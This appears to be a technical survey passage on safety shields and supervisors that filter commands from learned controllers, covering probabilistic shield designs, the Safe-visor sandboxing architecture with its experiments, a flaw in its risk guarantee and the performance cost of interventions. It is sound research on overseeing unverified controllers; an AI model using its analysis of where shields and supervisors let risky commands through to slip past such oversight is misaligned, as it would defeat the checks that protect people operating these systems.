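| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield never changes a command of a controller that stays within the limit. If the coin shows heads, the shield must allow the fatal command, because the second controller in the table may have proposed it. After tails, it must allow the command because the third controller may have proposed it. The shield therefore never stops the fourth controller, which violates the specification in every run. A shield that blocks the fatal command in one of the two states limits the risk to 0.5, but it changes a command of a controller that was within the limit.

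The shield observes only the state that occurred, while the controller's risk also depends on what it would have done in the other state. A longer memory does not help, because no run contains both states. The theorem applies to shields that work with any controller and cannot inspect its inner workings. A component that could query the network for its command in the other state could tell the second controller from the fourth, but it would then be verifying the controller, which shields are meant to avoid.

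The same conflict arises for every tolerated probability above 0 and below 1. Suppose the limit is 10 percent, and that 85 percent of runs end safely at once, 5 percent fail at once, and 5 percent lead to each of the two states. A controller that gives a fatal command in only one of these states violates the specification in 10 percent of runs, which is within the limit, but one that does so in both violates it in 15 percent. The conflict disappears when the tolerated probability is zero, because a single fatal command in any reachable state then puts the controller over the limit. The shield can therefore evaluate each command without knowing the rest of the controller's behaviour.

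Researchers recognised the difficulty before anyone proved it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), the conference version of the work on threshold shields, notes that there is no notion of a maximally permissive policy for probabilistic guarantees.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Since no shield can have both properties, Heck and colleagues define one that is fully permissive and another that is fully safe. Both track the choices made so far, but they make different assumptions about the situations that did not occur.

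The *optimistic shield* assumes that the controller would have chosen the safest commands in all of them. It adds up the *incurred risk*, to which each step contributes

P · (R_after − R_before)

where P is the probability that the plant reaches this step along the path it took, and R_before and R_after are the lowest achievable violation probabilities before and after the choice. The shield permits a choice as long as the total does not exceed an allowance, which is the tolerated probability minus the lowest probability achievable at the start. Otherwise it permits only the safest commands.

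For the drone, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first short cut raises the achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19, which uses 0.09 of the allowance. The drone reaches the second leg with probability 0.9, so a second short cut would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. The total of 0.171 would exceed the allowance, so the shield forces a detour and the drone's risk stays at 0.19.

In the coin example, the allowance is 0.5. A fatal command after heads adds a risk of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is exactly the allowance. The same is true after tails, so the shield lets the fourth controller through. The optimistic shield never changes a command of a controller within the limit. However, its safety guarantee is weak because it only ensures that the choices in any single run are ones that some controller within the limit could have made.

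The *pessimistic shield* assumes that the controller would have chosen the most dangerous commands in every situation that did not occur. It therefore permits a risk only after the controller has made enough safe choices. Each choice contributes P times the amount by which it lowers the highest possible violation probability, and these contributions must add up to at least the highest possible violation probability at the start minus the tolerated one.

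For the drone, this is 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. A short cut on the first leg doesn't lower the worst case, so the shield replaces it with a detour. The detour lowers the worst case by 0.081, from 0.271 to 0.19, which is enough for the shield to permit a short cut on the second leg. The drone again gets one short cut, but one leg later than with the optimistic shield.

In the coin example, the controller would have to earn 0.5 before its only choice, so the shield blocks the fatal command in both states. The violation probability is then zero, although the designer accepts 0.5. The pessimistic shield keeps every controller within the limit. It intervenes only when the choices so far are also consistent with some controller that breaks the limit, but they often are at the start of a run.

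### Saturated shields

*Saturated* shields fall between these two. A saturated shield guarantees safety, and no other safe shield allows all the same controllers and at least one more. In the coin example, one saturated shield permits the fatal command after heads and blocks it after tails, while another does the reverse. Each allows a controller that the other changes, so neither is more permissive than the other.

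There are infinitely many others, because a controller may also choose commands at random. For example, a shield could permit the fatal command with a probability of up to 0.3 after heads and up to 0.7 after tails. The highest possible violation probability is still 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. The specification does not determine how to divide the risk, so the designer has to decide.

| Shield | Keeps every controller within the limit | Never changes a controller within the limit | Fatal command in the coin example |
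|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute safety | yes | no | blocked in both states |
| Threshold, 0 < δ < 1 | no | no | blocked in both states |
| Optimistic | no | yes | allowed in both states |
| Pessimistic | yes | no | blocked in both states |
| Saturated | yes | no | can be allowed in one state |

The threshold shield is neither safe nor fully permissive. It can be unsafe, as in the drone example, and it can also be needlessly strict. If some command has no risk, "best" is zero and the formula rejects every command with any risk, even if no controller could exceed the limit.

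Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one. They approach it step by step from a log of the controller's behaviour:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest commands.
2. Take the next entry from the log, which consists of the history of a run up to some step and the choice the controller made there.
3. Calculate the highest violation probability that any controller could reach if the shield also permitted this choice.
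4. Permit the choice if this probability is within the limit, and discard it otherwise.

The shield is safe after every round. The order of the log affects which choices it permits, because permitting one choice may use up risk that a later, more useful one would need. If a run with heads comes first in the coin example, the shield permits the fatal command after heads and never after tails.

An *online* version starts without a log and extends the shield after every run. It must reject a new choice the first time and can permit it only in later runs. If the shield changed during the run, it would permit the fatal command as soon as the controller proposed it, however the coin landed. Every intermediate shield would be safe, but the fourth controller would violate the specification in every run.

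### What the shields allowed in experiments

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated tasks. In the corridor task, an agent crosses a grid of 5 by 3 slippery cells with a pit. In two others, a drone makes deliveries among obstacles and other drones, on grids of 13 by 8 and 21 by 15 cells. In the fourth, a power manager tries to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. Each task has three agents: a greedy one trained without regard to safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that picks commands at random. The researchers calculated each shield's acceptance rate, the share of the agent's choices it allowed over the first 50 steps.

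The table gives the results for a tolerated violation probability of 20 percent. "Absolute" is the shield for absolute safety, under which no violations can occur in these tasks. "Offline" is the step-by-step construction, using a log of one million steps.

| Task and agent | Violations without a shield | Allowed, absolute | Allowed, offline | Violations, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 12.5% | 2.0% | 96.8% | 12.5% |
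| Corridor, timid | 12.5% | 2.0% | 99.7% | 12.5% |
| Corridor, random | 73.3% | 11.6% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| Power, greedy | 47.9% | 77.1% | 90.8% | 9.7% |
| Power, timid | 6.3% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 0.0% |
| Power, random | 13.1% | 79.8% | 84.1% | 0.6% |
| Small drone task, greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| Small drone task, timid | 1.4% | 55.4% | 85.5% | 1.1% |
| Small drone task, random | 96.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
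| Large drone task, greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% | 74.3% | 20.0% |
| Large drone task, timid | 1.6% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 0.4% |
| Large drone task, random | almost 100% | 76.2% | 76.6% | 7.4% |

The greedy agent in the corridor shows how much an absolute shield can overblock. Without a shield, the agent's violation probability is 12.5 percent, which is within the limit. Yet the absolute shield allows only 2 percent of its choices, probably because the agent keeps repeating a rejected proposal, as the car held at the wall did. The offline shield allows 96.8 percent. It still changes some commands of an acceptable agent, and the results do not show whether safety requires these changes or whether they occur because the log was too short.

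The rate also depends heavily on the limit. When the designer tolerates a risk of 10 percent instead of 20, the same agent exceeds the limit, and the offline shield allows only 20.2 percent of its choices. At 5 percent, the offline shield allows no more than the absolute shield does.

The acceptance rates do not reflect how dangerous the agents are without a shield. In the large drone task, the random agent almost always fails, yet the absolute shield allows 76 percent of its choices. The greedy agent in the corridor fails in one run out of eight, but an absolute shield allows only 2 percent of its choices. Even within the small drone task, the random agent fails most often and still has the highest acceptance rate under the absolute shield, ahead of the timid agent, which fails in only 1.4 percent of runs.

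An engineer cannot use a high acceptance rate as evidence that a controller would be safe without its shield. If the shield accepts the 94 percent of proposals that are harmless and blocks the 6 percent that are fatal, the controller's chance of surviving 50 steps without it is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5 percent.

The designs without a safety guarantee often exceeded the limit by a wide margin. Under the optimistic shield with a 1 percent limit, the random agent failed in 78.5 percent of runs of the large drone task. Heck and colleagues also tested two threshold shields. The one with the ratio δ behaved exactly like the absolute shield, because every task has a risk-free strategy. The other allows a command if its risk exceeds that of the safest command by no more than a fixed amount. It let through every command of the greedy power manager, so the violation probability stayed at 47.9 percent despite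 a 1 percent limit.

The fixed-amount version sometimes did well. At a limit of 20 percent, it allowed 91.5 percent of the greedy agent's choices in the large drone task, compared with 74.3 percent for the offline shield, and the agent failed in 13.9 percent of runs. But its design doesn't guarantee that failures stay within the limit, so a designer would have to measure the risk again for every new controller.

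The pessimistic shield was safe but hardly more permissive than the absolute one in any of the tasks. Among the safe shields, the offline and online constructions gained the most permissiveness, with the online one usually slightly less permissive. Neither improved on the absolute shield for the random agent in the small drone task. A random agent seldom repeats a history, so permission for one history probably helps little later. A variant that decides by the current state alone did better here, allowing 81.2 percent of the choices at a violation probability of 2.7 percent. It did worse in the corridor, where it allowed 73.5 percent of the choices for the greedy agent.

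These shields need only modest time and memory to run. In the small drone task, the online shield handled about 700 commands per second, simulation included, compared with 2,700 for the absolute shield, and the extra memory stayed below 500 megabytes in all tasks. An adequate model is harder to obtain, because the proofs assume that the designer knows all transition probabilities exactly.

### Letting the controller divide the risk

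The conflict in the coin example arises because the shield has no information about what the controller would do in the other state. Some designs require the controller to commit in advance. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the controller proposes a command along with a "safety level" for each possible next state, which limits the risk the controller may take from that state. The shield checks that the average of these levels, weighted by the probability of each state, is within the current limit.

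Before the coin toss, a controller could set the levels to 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Their average is 0.5, so the shield accepts them, and it later permits the fatal command only after heads. Levels set this way can describe both the second and third controllers in the coin table. The fourth would need a level of 1 in both states, so its average would be 1, which exceeds the limit.

The paper proves that every memoryless policy of this kind is safe and that the best of them comes close to the highest reward any safe policy can achieve. This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues because the shield receives information that theirs do not. However, the controller needs an additional output, so an engineer cannot simply attach the shield to a finished network.

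The guarantee also depends on how accurately the shield can calculate future risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues study shields with such a budget for plants whose probabilities are uncertain. They prove under certain conditions that the shield can reproduce the behaviour of every safe controller if its risk bounds are exact. If the bounds are off by up to e, the behaviour may differ with a probability of up to

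e / (e + p − β)

where p is the tolerated probability and β is the shield's bound on the risk at the start. With p = 0.2, β = 0.1 and an error of 0.01, this is about 9 percent. The loss grows as the limit approaches the risk that the plant cannot avoid.

The shield in *ProSh* (2025) relies on learned cost estimates, so errors in those estimates weaken safety. If the estimates are off by at most Δ, the expected total cost of a shielded policy can exceed its starting budget by up to Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for later costs. With γ = 0.99, the excess can be as large as 100Δ.

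### Requirements of progress

Specifications that require something to happen eventually also lack a most permissive shield, even without probabilities. Suppose a warehouse robot must visit an inspection point again and again but earns rewards only for deliveries. A shield could allow every command after which the robot can still reach the inspection point. Every delivery meets this condition, so the shield allows them all and the robot postpones the inspection forever, although each postponement is harmless by itself. The threshold shield fails in a similar way, because its check at each step relies on the controller behaving better from the next step on.

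No deadline suits every controller, as with the command that has to occur at least once. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) describes the required progress without a deadline. A *strategy template* combines the usual rule for staying in the winning region with rules about groups of transitions. If the plant infinitely often reaches a state where a transition from the group begins, it must also take transitions from the group infinitely often. For the robot, one such rule might be that if it passes a certain junction again and again, it must turn towards the inspection point again and again.

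This is still a liveness property, so a shield cannot wait for a violation. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that uses the probabilities many learned controllers assign to each command. It removes commands that would leave the winning region and raises the probabilities of those that make progress. In a simplified version, the shield would give the robot at least a 1 percent chance of turning towards the inspection point each time it passes the junction. The chance that it has not turned after 500 passes is then at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, and it approaches zero as the robot continues.

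An enforcement parameter sets how strongly the shield pushes for progress, and the user can change it during operation, for example when a battery is running low. Anand and colleagues prove that a suitable setting brings the expected reward as close as desired to the optimum without a shield, provided the plant can get from any state in the winning region to any other. Weak enforcement reduces reward only slightly but may delay progress for a long time. Their experiments use a robot on a simulated factory grid, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger plants. An acceptance rate is hard to define for this shield because the shield changes the probabilities from which a command is drawn, rather than replacing a command already chosen.

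### Limits on acceleration and jerk

Unlike a tolerance for risk, limits on acceleration and jerk still allow a most permissive shield, even though the current position alone does not determine which commands are acceptable. Cano and colleagues compute this shield for such *higher-order* safety specifications, and it stores k positions for a limit on the k-th derivative.

A small game proves that a shorter memory can fail. The environment first moves the plant to one of two cells, which represent 0 and 1. The plant then passes through k − 1 identical cells, after which the controller has to repeat the number. A shield that remembers the last k positions can rule out the wrong answer. One that remembers only k − 1 has just the identical cells in memory, so it cannot determine which answer is wrong. More memory supplies the missing information here, but not in the coin example, where that information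 concerns a state that never occurred.

Even the most permissive shield allows fewer actions when the specification is stricter. Cano and colleagues simulated a vehicle that tries to keep its speed up while approaching a wall or an obstacle, and added limits on higher derivatives one at a time. With each added limit, the vehicle tended to avoid high speeds and sharp turns more, and in the wall example it took longer to finish.

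## A supervisor that accepts commands until a risk allowance is used up

The *Safe-visor* architecture keeps the probability of violating the specification within a set limit for plants with continuous states and random disturbances, whatever controller steers them. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2021) takes the idea from computer security, where a sandbox lets an untrusted program access the rest of a system only under fixed rules.

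The architecture has two parts. The *safety advisor* is a fallback controller that minimises the violation probability over a fixed number of steps, without regard to the plant's task. The *supervisor* checks each command from the unverified controller and executes either that command or the advisor's. The designer chooses η, the highest tolerable violation probability over the whole run.

### An allowance for 20 steps

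Suppose a run lasts 20 steps. On 12 of them, the controller proposes a cautious command that carries no risk. On the other 8, it proposes a bold command that causes a violation with probability 0.01. The advisor's commands carry no risk. A simple supervisor could add up the risks of the bold commands it has accepted and reject the next one if accepting it would push the total above η.

| η | Bold commands accepted | All commands accepted | Acceptance rate |
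|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 of 8 | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 5 of 8 | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| 0.08 | 8 of 8 | 20 of 20 | 100% |

The controller makes the same proposals in all three cases. The supervisor uses up the allowance on the earliest risky commands, even if later ones would be more useful.

The real supervisor multiplies probabilities of staying safe instead of adding risks. At each step, it calculates

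estimated violation probability = 1 − C₁ · C₂

and accepts the command if the result is at most η. C₁ covers the past. For each earlier step, the supervisor takes the probability that the executed command would not cause a violation at that step, and C₁ is the product of these probabilities. C₂ covers the future. It is the probability that no violation follows if the plant executes the proposed command and the advisor takes over afterwards.

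When the controller proposes its eighth bold command, C₁ is 0.99⁷ and C₂ is 0.99, so the estimate is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 percent instead of 8. The acceptance rates in the table stay the same, but the additive picture leaves out more important things than this small difference:

- The advisor's own commands usually carry some risk, which takes up part of the allowance from the start.
- Each accepted or rejected command changes the plant's state, and with it the risk of later commands.
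- A command may be harmless now but lead to a state where a later violation is more likely. This risk is part of C₂, and it disappears from the estimate if the plant happens to reach a good state. The allowance can therefore recover, whereas a risk that has entered C₁ stays there.

### Relating the plant to its abstraction

The designer computes the advisor and the probabilities for a finite abstraction, which groups the plant's states into cells. The first version of Safe-visor did not account for the error this grouping introduces, so its proof covered only the abstraction. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* extends the guarantee to the plant.

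In this version, the supervisor simulates the abstraction while the plant runs and keeps the two close. For every command the abstraction receives, there must be a plant command that will probably keep them close at the next step. A proof about the abstraction then also applies to the plant, with a margin for the distance between them.

Formally, let x be the plant's state and x̂ the abstraction's. The *output* h(x) consists of the quantities that the specification mentions, and ĥ(x̂) is the corresponding output of the abstraction. An *(ε, δ)-approximate probabilistic relation* is a set R of pairs (x, x̂) that meets three conditions:

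1. For every pair in R, the outputs h(x) and ĥ(x̂) are at most ε apart.
2. For every pair in R and every command û to the abstraction, there is a command u to the plant such that the next pair of states is in R with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The initial states form a pair in R.

The supervisor now makes two checks at every step:

- **Relation check.** The supervisor looks for a command to the abstraction that would keep the pair in R with probability at least 1 − δ if the plant executed the proposed command. If there is none, it rejects the proposal without estimating its risk. If there are several, it uses the one with the highest estimated risk.
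- **Risk check.** The supervisor calculates 1 − C₁ · C₂ for the abstraction and accepts the proposal if the result is at most η.

Both ε and δ make the risk check stricter. The supervisor treats a state of the abstraction as safe only if every output within ε of it is safe. It also multiplies the probability of staying safe by 1 − δ at every step. With δ = 0.01, this multiplication alone raises the estimated risk to 18 percent over 20 steps, so a long run with a low η needs a δ very close to zero.

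The specification can include rules with memory, which an automaton tracks as it does for the valve rule. It can also require the plant to reach a target by a deadline. The formula for the estimate is then longer, but the two checks don't change.

### Heater, traffic light, cars and motor

Zhong and colleagues simulated each plant at least 100,000 times, with the unverified controller alone and with Safe-visor.

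| Plant | η | Commands accepted | Runs that met the specification, with Safe-visor | Without Safe-visor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room heater | 1% | 19.12% | 99.02% | 0% |
| Traffic light | 0.05% | 8.51% | 99.958% | 0% |
| Two cars | 10% | 27.27% | at least 90% | 55.87% |
| Electric motor | 0.1% | 84.73% | 100% | 0% |
| Quadrotor, east–west | 1% | 70.51% | 100% | 0% |
| Quadrotor, north–south | 1% | 70.03% | 100% | 0% |

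The heater has to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for six hours, in 40 steps of nine minutes. The room starts at 19.01 °C, and the controller always proposes to leave the heater off. The temperature may leave the range in at most 1 percent of runs. With the advisor alone, it does so in 0.82 percent of runs, which leaves little of the allowance for the controller. With the controller and advisor combined, it does so in 0.98 percent.

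The traffic light controls one of two entrances to a stretch of road where the traffic density has to stay below 20. The controller alternates between red and green regardless of traffic. The advisor alone fails in 0.011 percent of runs, below the limit of 0.05 percent, but the remaining allowance has to last 8,186 steps, or more than 13 hours. The supervisor accepts 8.51 percent of the commands.

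In the third example, one car follows another. The distance between them must fall to 3 or less within eight steps, stay there for three more, and always remain between 0 and 10. The controller sends random commands. A grid over all three state variables would have a million cells, and its transition probabilities would take up about 149,000 gigabytes. *Safe-visor Architecture* therefore reduces the model to a single variable and divides it into 100 cells, whose transition probabilities take up 1.55 megabytes.

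The electric motor's current and speed must stay within limits for seven minutes, or 21,000 steps. Once the speed has come near 2π radians per second, it must stay between 1.75π and 2.25π. The controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to follow a target speed. The network violates the specification in every run without Safe-visor and in no run with it.

The supervisor's calculations take about 0.03 milliseconds per step for the heater and the traffic light, and 0.38 milliseconds for the motor, which needs a command every 20 milliseconds. Using 100 cells instead of 1,600 reduces the motor's calculation time to 0.24 milliseconds but raises ε from 0.11 to 0.50. Using 3,600 cells increases the time to 0.50 milliseconds and lowers ε to 0.08. Finer cells also lower the violation probability that the advisor can guarantee. The paper does not report how finer cells affect the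 acceptance rate.

### A quadrotor above a moving vehicle

*Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) adds an opponent who influences the plant. Its supervisor and advisor allow for the worst move the opponent could make after seeing the controller's command.

The plant is a quadrotor that follows a vehicle on the ground, and the opponent is the vehicle's acceleration. For one minute, or 600 steps, the quadrotor must stay within half a metre of the vehicle in both directions. In the north–south direction, whenever the distance is 0.3 metres or less, it must also be at most 0.4 metres at the next step and at most 0.45 metres at the one after.

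In simulation, the quadrotor's controller sent random commands. No run with Safe-visor violated the specification, and the supervisor accepted about 70 percent of the commands. The vehicle also moved randomly, so these runs did not test the worst case that the guarantee covers. The supervisor took 2.4 milliseconds per step on average.

The researchers then flew a real quadrotor while the vehicle drove a clover-shaped course. A neural network trained in simulation chose target positions, and a simple position controller turned them into commands. The quadrotor left the permitted range in the north–south direction without Safe-visor but stayed within the limits with it. The calculations took 3.4 to 4.2 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond step.

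In this flight, the supervisor accepted only 2.5 percent of commands in the east–west direction and 8 percent in the north–south direction. In a one-minute run, that is 15 and 48 commands out of 600, so the advisor was in control almost all the time. The flight is good evidence that the advisor works on real hardware, but little evidence of how much of a trained controller's skill the architecture can preserve.

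*Towards Safe AI* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses the quadrotor task again and comes with published code. Its η is the lowest acceptable probability of *satisfying* the specification, so a supervisor that tolerates a 1 percent probability of violation has η = 0.99 instead of 0.01. The two checks are otherwise the same. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach from safety to security.

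### What determines the acceptance rate

None of the case studies tests the same controller with several values of η. The values in the table come from different plants and show no pattern. For example, the motor has one of the lowest limits but the highest acceptance rate. Given the same history, a supervisor with a higher η accepts every command that one with a lower η accepts. This may not hold over a whole run, as with the delivery robot at the fork.

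As in the experiments of Heck and colleagues, a high acceptance rate does not mean the controller is safe by itself. Without the supervisor, the random controller for the cars meets the specification in 56 percent of runs, and the motor's network never meets its specification. The supervisor accepts 27 percent of the random controller's commands and 85 percent of the network's.

Even more surprisingly, the supervisor on the quadrotor accepted far more commands from a random controller than from a trained one. The test conditions differed, and Zhong and colleagues explain that the network performed worse on the real quadrotor because the model used for training did not match it. Another possible reason is that random errors partly cancel out, while a systematic error keeps pushing the plant towards the same limit.

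The abstraction can matter more than either η or the controller. The papers do not count the rejections from each check separately, but the published figures for the two cars allow an estimate. Commands range from −8 to 8, and the relation's tolerance is so small that two commands can both pass the relation check in the same state only if they differ by at most about 8.4. So at most 52 percent of random commands can pass this check, wherever the cars are.

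The supervisor rejected 73 percent of the commands, so at least 48 percentage points come from the relation check, which rejects commands that the simplified model could not follow, whether or not they were dangerous. Since this check does not depend on η, the supervisor would accept less than 52 percent of this controller's commands even if the designer tolerated every violation.

The same calculation for the quadrotor depends on the range of commands available to its abstraction. The paper gives this range as "0.12 ≤ û ≤ 0.12", which is a misprint. If the range is −0.12 to 0.12, at least 25 percent of random commands fail the relation check, which would explain most of the rejections. If it is −1.2 to 1.2, which fits the other figures better, the check may reject almost none.

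The abstraction can also cause rejections in the risk check. For 2,500 of the 21,000 steps, the target speed of the motor's network was 1.78π radians per second, 0.09 above the lower limit. The abstraction's output may differ from the motor's by 0.11, so it is very hard for the supervisor to confirm that this speed is safe. Rejecting every command in this phase would account for 12 percentage points of the supervisor's 15 percent overall rejection rate.

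### A gap in the guarantee

The papers state that the violation probability never exceeds η, whatever the unverified controller does. Their proof starts with the probability that the plant stays safe, averaged over all possible runs. It then replaces each average over possible next states with the worst next state, which leaves a single worst run. If C₁ · C₂ is at least 1 − η on that run, the plant stays safe with probability at least 1 − η.

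The supervisor accepts a command only if it satisfies this inequality. But after bad luck, the plant may reach a state where no command satisfies it, not even the advisor's. The proofs in Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo's paper and in the quadrotor paper do not cover this case, and a small example shows that the limit can be violated.

Suppose η is 10 percent and the abstraction matches the plant exactly. The controller's first command cannot cause an immediate violation, but it leads to one of two states with equal probability. Even the advisor has a 20 percent risk of a violation in the bad state, but it has no risk in the good state.

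1. The estimate for the first command is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 percent, so the supervisor accepts it.
2. If the plant reaches the good state, C₁ is still 1, because the first step carried no immediate risk. The controller proposes a command with a 10 percent risk, and the supervisor accepts that too.
3. If the plant reaches the bad state, the supervisor rejects every proposal, but the advisor's 20 percent risk remains.

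The overall violation probability is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 percent. The supervisor has used the allowance twice, because the estimate in the good state no longer includes the risk of having reached the bad one. The shield that makes the controller divide its allowance among the possible next states avoids this error. Under that shield, the bad state would need 20 percent, so the good state would have to get zero to keep the average at 10.

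Safe-visor kept violations within η in all the simulations. To prove that this bound holds for a particular plant, a designer would have to rule out cases like this one, for example by showing that the advisor's risk varies little between the states a command can lead to.

### Which safe controllers the supervisor overrules

Even without the gap, Safe-visor would not contradict the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues, because it overrules many controllers that are within the limit.

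In the coin example, the toss itself cannot cause a violation, so C₁ is 1. The fatal command makes a violation certain, so C₂ is 0 and the estimate is 100 percent, twice the limit. The supervisor therefore rejects the fatal command after either heads or tails, even from the two controllers that would choose it after only one of them.

More generally, the supervisor overrules controllers that take a large risk in a rare situation. Suppose a situation arises in 1 percent of runs, and a controller then gives a command with a 20 percent risk but takes no other risks. Its overall violation probability is 0.2 percent, which is well within the limit if η is 1 percent. But when the situation arises, the supervisor estimates a risk of 20 percent and rejects the command. The optimistic shield would multiply this risk by the probability of reaching the situation, get 0.2 percent, and accept the command.

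## What interventions cost and how to make them cheaper

When a shield intervenes, it replaces the learned controller's command with one that often serves the task less well. The intervention rate measures how often the shield replaces commands, but not how much each replacement reduces task performance. A short calculation combines the two to give the loss in return.

### From the intervention rate to the loss in return

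Let V(x) be the expected return from state x if the learned controller runs without a shield. Let Q(x, u) be the expected return if the plant first executes the command u and the learned controller then continues without a shield. The *disadvantage* of u is

D(x, u) = V(x) − Q(x, u)

For a deterministic controller, the disadvantage of its own command is zero, because V and Q then describe the same run.

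Suppose a run with the shield passes through the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and earns the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. On average, the disadvantage at step t equals V(xₜ) − rₜ − γV(xₜ₊₁), where the discount factor γ is the number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Weighting step t by γᵗ and adding up all the steps gives

[V(x₀) − r₀ − γV(x₁)] + γ[V(x₁) − r₁ − γV(x₂)] + γ²[V(x₂) − r₂ − γV(x₃)] + …

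Every V except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. This leaves V(x₀), the return without the shield, minus r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the return with it. The loss is therefore the discounted sum of the disadvantages along the shielded run. Sham Kakade and John Langford published this result, called the *performance difference lemma*, in 2002.

If the learned controller is deterministic, only the interventions contribute to the sum. The weights of all steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

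loss = intervention rate × average disadvantage / (1 − γ)

The intervention rate and the average disadvantage in this formula both give step t the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so early interventions count more than late ones. Both are calculated over the states that the plant visits with the shield active.

With an intervention rate of 5 percent, an average disadvantage of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 1.0. The discount weights add up to 100 steps, so this equals the loss from five interventions that each lower the return by 0.2.

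When a controller draws its commands at random, the commands the shield accepts can also affect the performance loss, because disadvantage averages to zero over all the draws but not necessarily over the accepted ones.

### Why the rate says little about the cost

Three invented shields for a warehouse robot show how far the rate and the cost can diverge, again with γ = 0.99:

| What the shield does | Intervention rate | Average disadvantage | Effect on return |
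|---|---|---|---|
| Closes a short cut, which forces a long detour | 0.1% | 20 | −2.00 |
| Trims the robot's speed slightly | 60% | 0.001 | −0.06 |
| Stops the robot from driving off a ramp | 1% | −5 | +5.00 |

The first shield intervenes 600 times less often than the second but costs over 30 times as much. The third raises the return, because its commands are better than the ones they replace.

A beneficial intervention may look unimportant by itself. In the earlier example, a car stands at a wall, its controller keeps commanding acceleration, and the shield holds the car still. Suppose every metre driven earns a reward of 1 and a crash ends the run with a reward of −20. Without the shield the car would crash at once, so V is −20. Standing still for one step only postpones the crash, so Q is 0.99 × (−20) = −19.8, and the disadvantage is −0.2. The shield intervenes at every step, so the loss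 is 1 × (−0.2) / 0.01 = −20, which is a gain of 20 and equals the penalty the shield avoids.

The formula spreads this gain over all the interventions because each disadvantage is calculated as if the shield disappeared after one step. For the same reason, an indispensable intervention can look harmful. When the car was 4 metres from the wall at speed 3, the shield made it brake to speed 2 instead of accelerating to 4. If the learned controller had then continued without the shield, the car would have crashed at the next step either way, and braking would only have shortened its drive by 2 metres. The disadvantage is therefore 2, although the car could not have stopped in time without this intervention. An engineer who wants to find the interventions that reduce performance most should add up the disadvantages over a whole sequence instead of judging each one separately.

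The result also depends on the reward. If the reward did not penalize crashes, the formula would show no benefit from holding the car at the wall.

### A worst-case bound

A bound on the loss would be useful before anyone has run the shield. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, derive one for a filter that plans a short, safe path at every step, executes its first command and then plans again. They state that

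loss ≤ √2 · γ · A · √δ / (1 − γ)²

Here A is the largest advantage or disadvantage that any command has in any state. δ is an upper bound on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the distributions of the executed commands and the controller's own commands, in the state where they differ most. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

With γ = 0.99, A = 0.2 and a divergence δ of 0.01, the bound on the loss is 280. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound rules out no possible loss. The bound would guarantee a loss of at most 1 only if δ were below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

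The bound is loose partly because it assumes the worst state at every step, so it doesn't depend on how often the shield intervenes. It also includes an unnecessary factor of 1 / (1 − γ). Applying the lemma directly gives √2 · A · √δ / (1 − γ), which is 2.8 with the same numbers.

For discount factors below 0.5, the published bound can be lower than the actual loss. Suppose a controller chooses with equal probability between a command with reward 1 and one with reward 0, and the filter always executes the second. With γ = 0.01, the loss is about 0.5, but the bound is only 0.006. This hardly matters in practice, where discount factors are usually close to 1.

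The assumption that δ is finite is a bigger problem. The divergence is infinite if the filter executes a command to which the controller gives no probability. A deterministic controller gives all its probability to one command, so a single override in any state makes δ infinite and the bound useless. The divergence is also infinite if the controller draws from a continuous distribution and the filter always executes one particular command, since any single value has probability zero. Jun and Joa represent the filter's output as a narrow bell curve and let its width shrink to zero. This works for choosing a path, because the part of the divergence that grows without limit is the same for every path, but the divergence still becomes infinite.

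The assumption can hold for a restricting shield. If a random controller chooses from a finite list of commands and the shield removes some without changing the relative probabilities of the others, the divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the controller gave to the allowed commands. With p = 90 percent, the divergence is about 0.105. It is infinite only if the shield forbids every command the controller might have chosen.

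Jun and Joa compare returns with and without their filter in simulated parking tasks, but the comparison does not test the bound. They measured the unfiltered return of 528 in an environment without obstacles, and the filtered returns of 326 to 366 among obstacles. The difference therefore includes the return that any controller would lose by driving around the obstacles.

### Which command to substitute

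The loss formula suggests replacing a blocked command with the allowed command that has the smallest disadvantage. This value is rarely available to a shield, so the common designs use various proxies for it.

If the shield switches to a fallback controller, how much task performance is lost depends on how well the fallback does the task, and many fallbacks only stop the plant. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) point out in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can need considerable time to recover from a full stop.

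A shield that *projects* executes the allowed command nearest to the proposed one. If Q changes by at most L per unit change in the command, the disadvantage is at most L times the distance between the two commands. Projection minimizes this bound, but another allowed command may have a smaller disadvantage.

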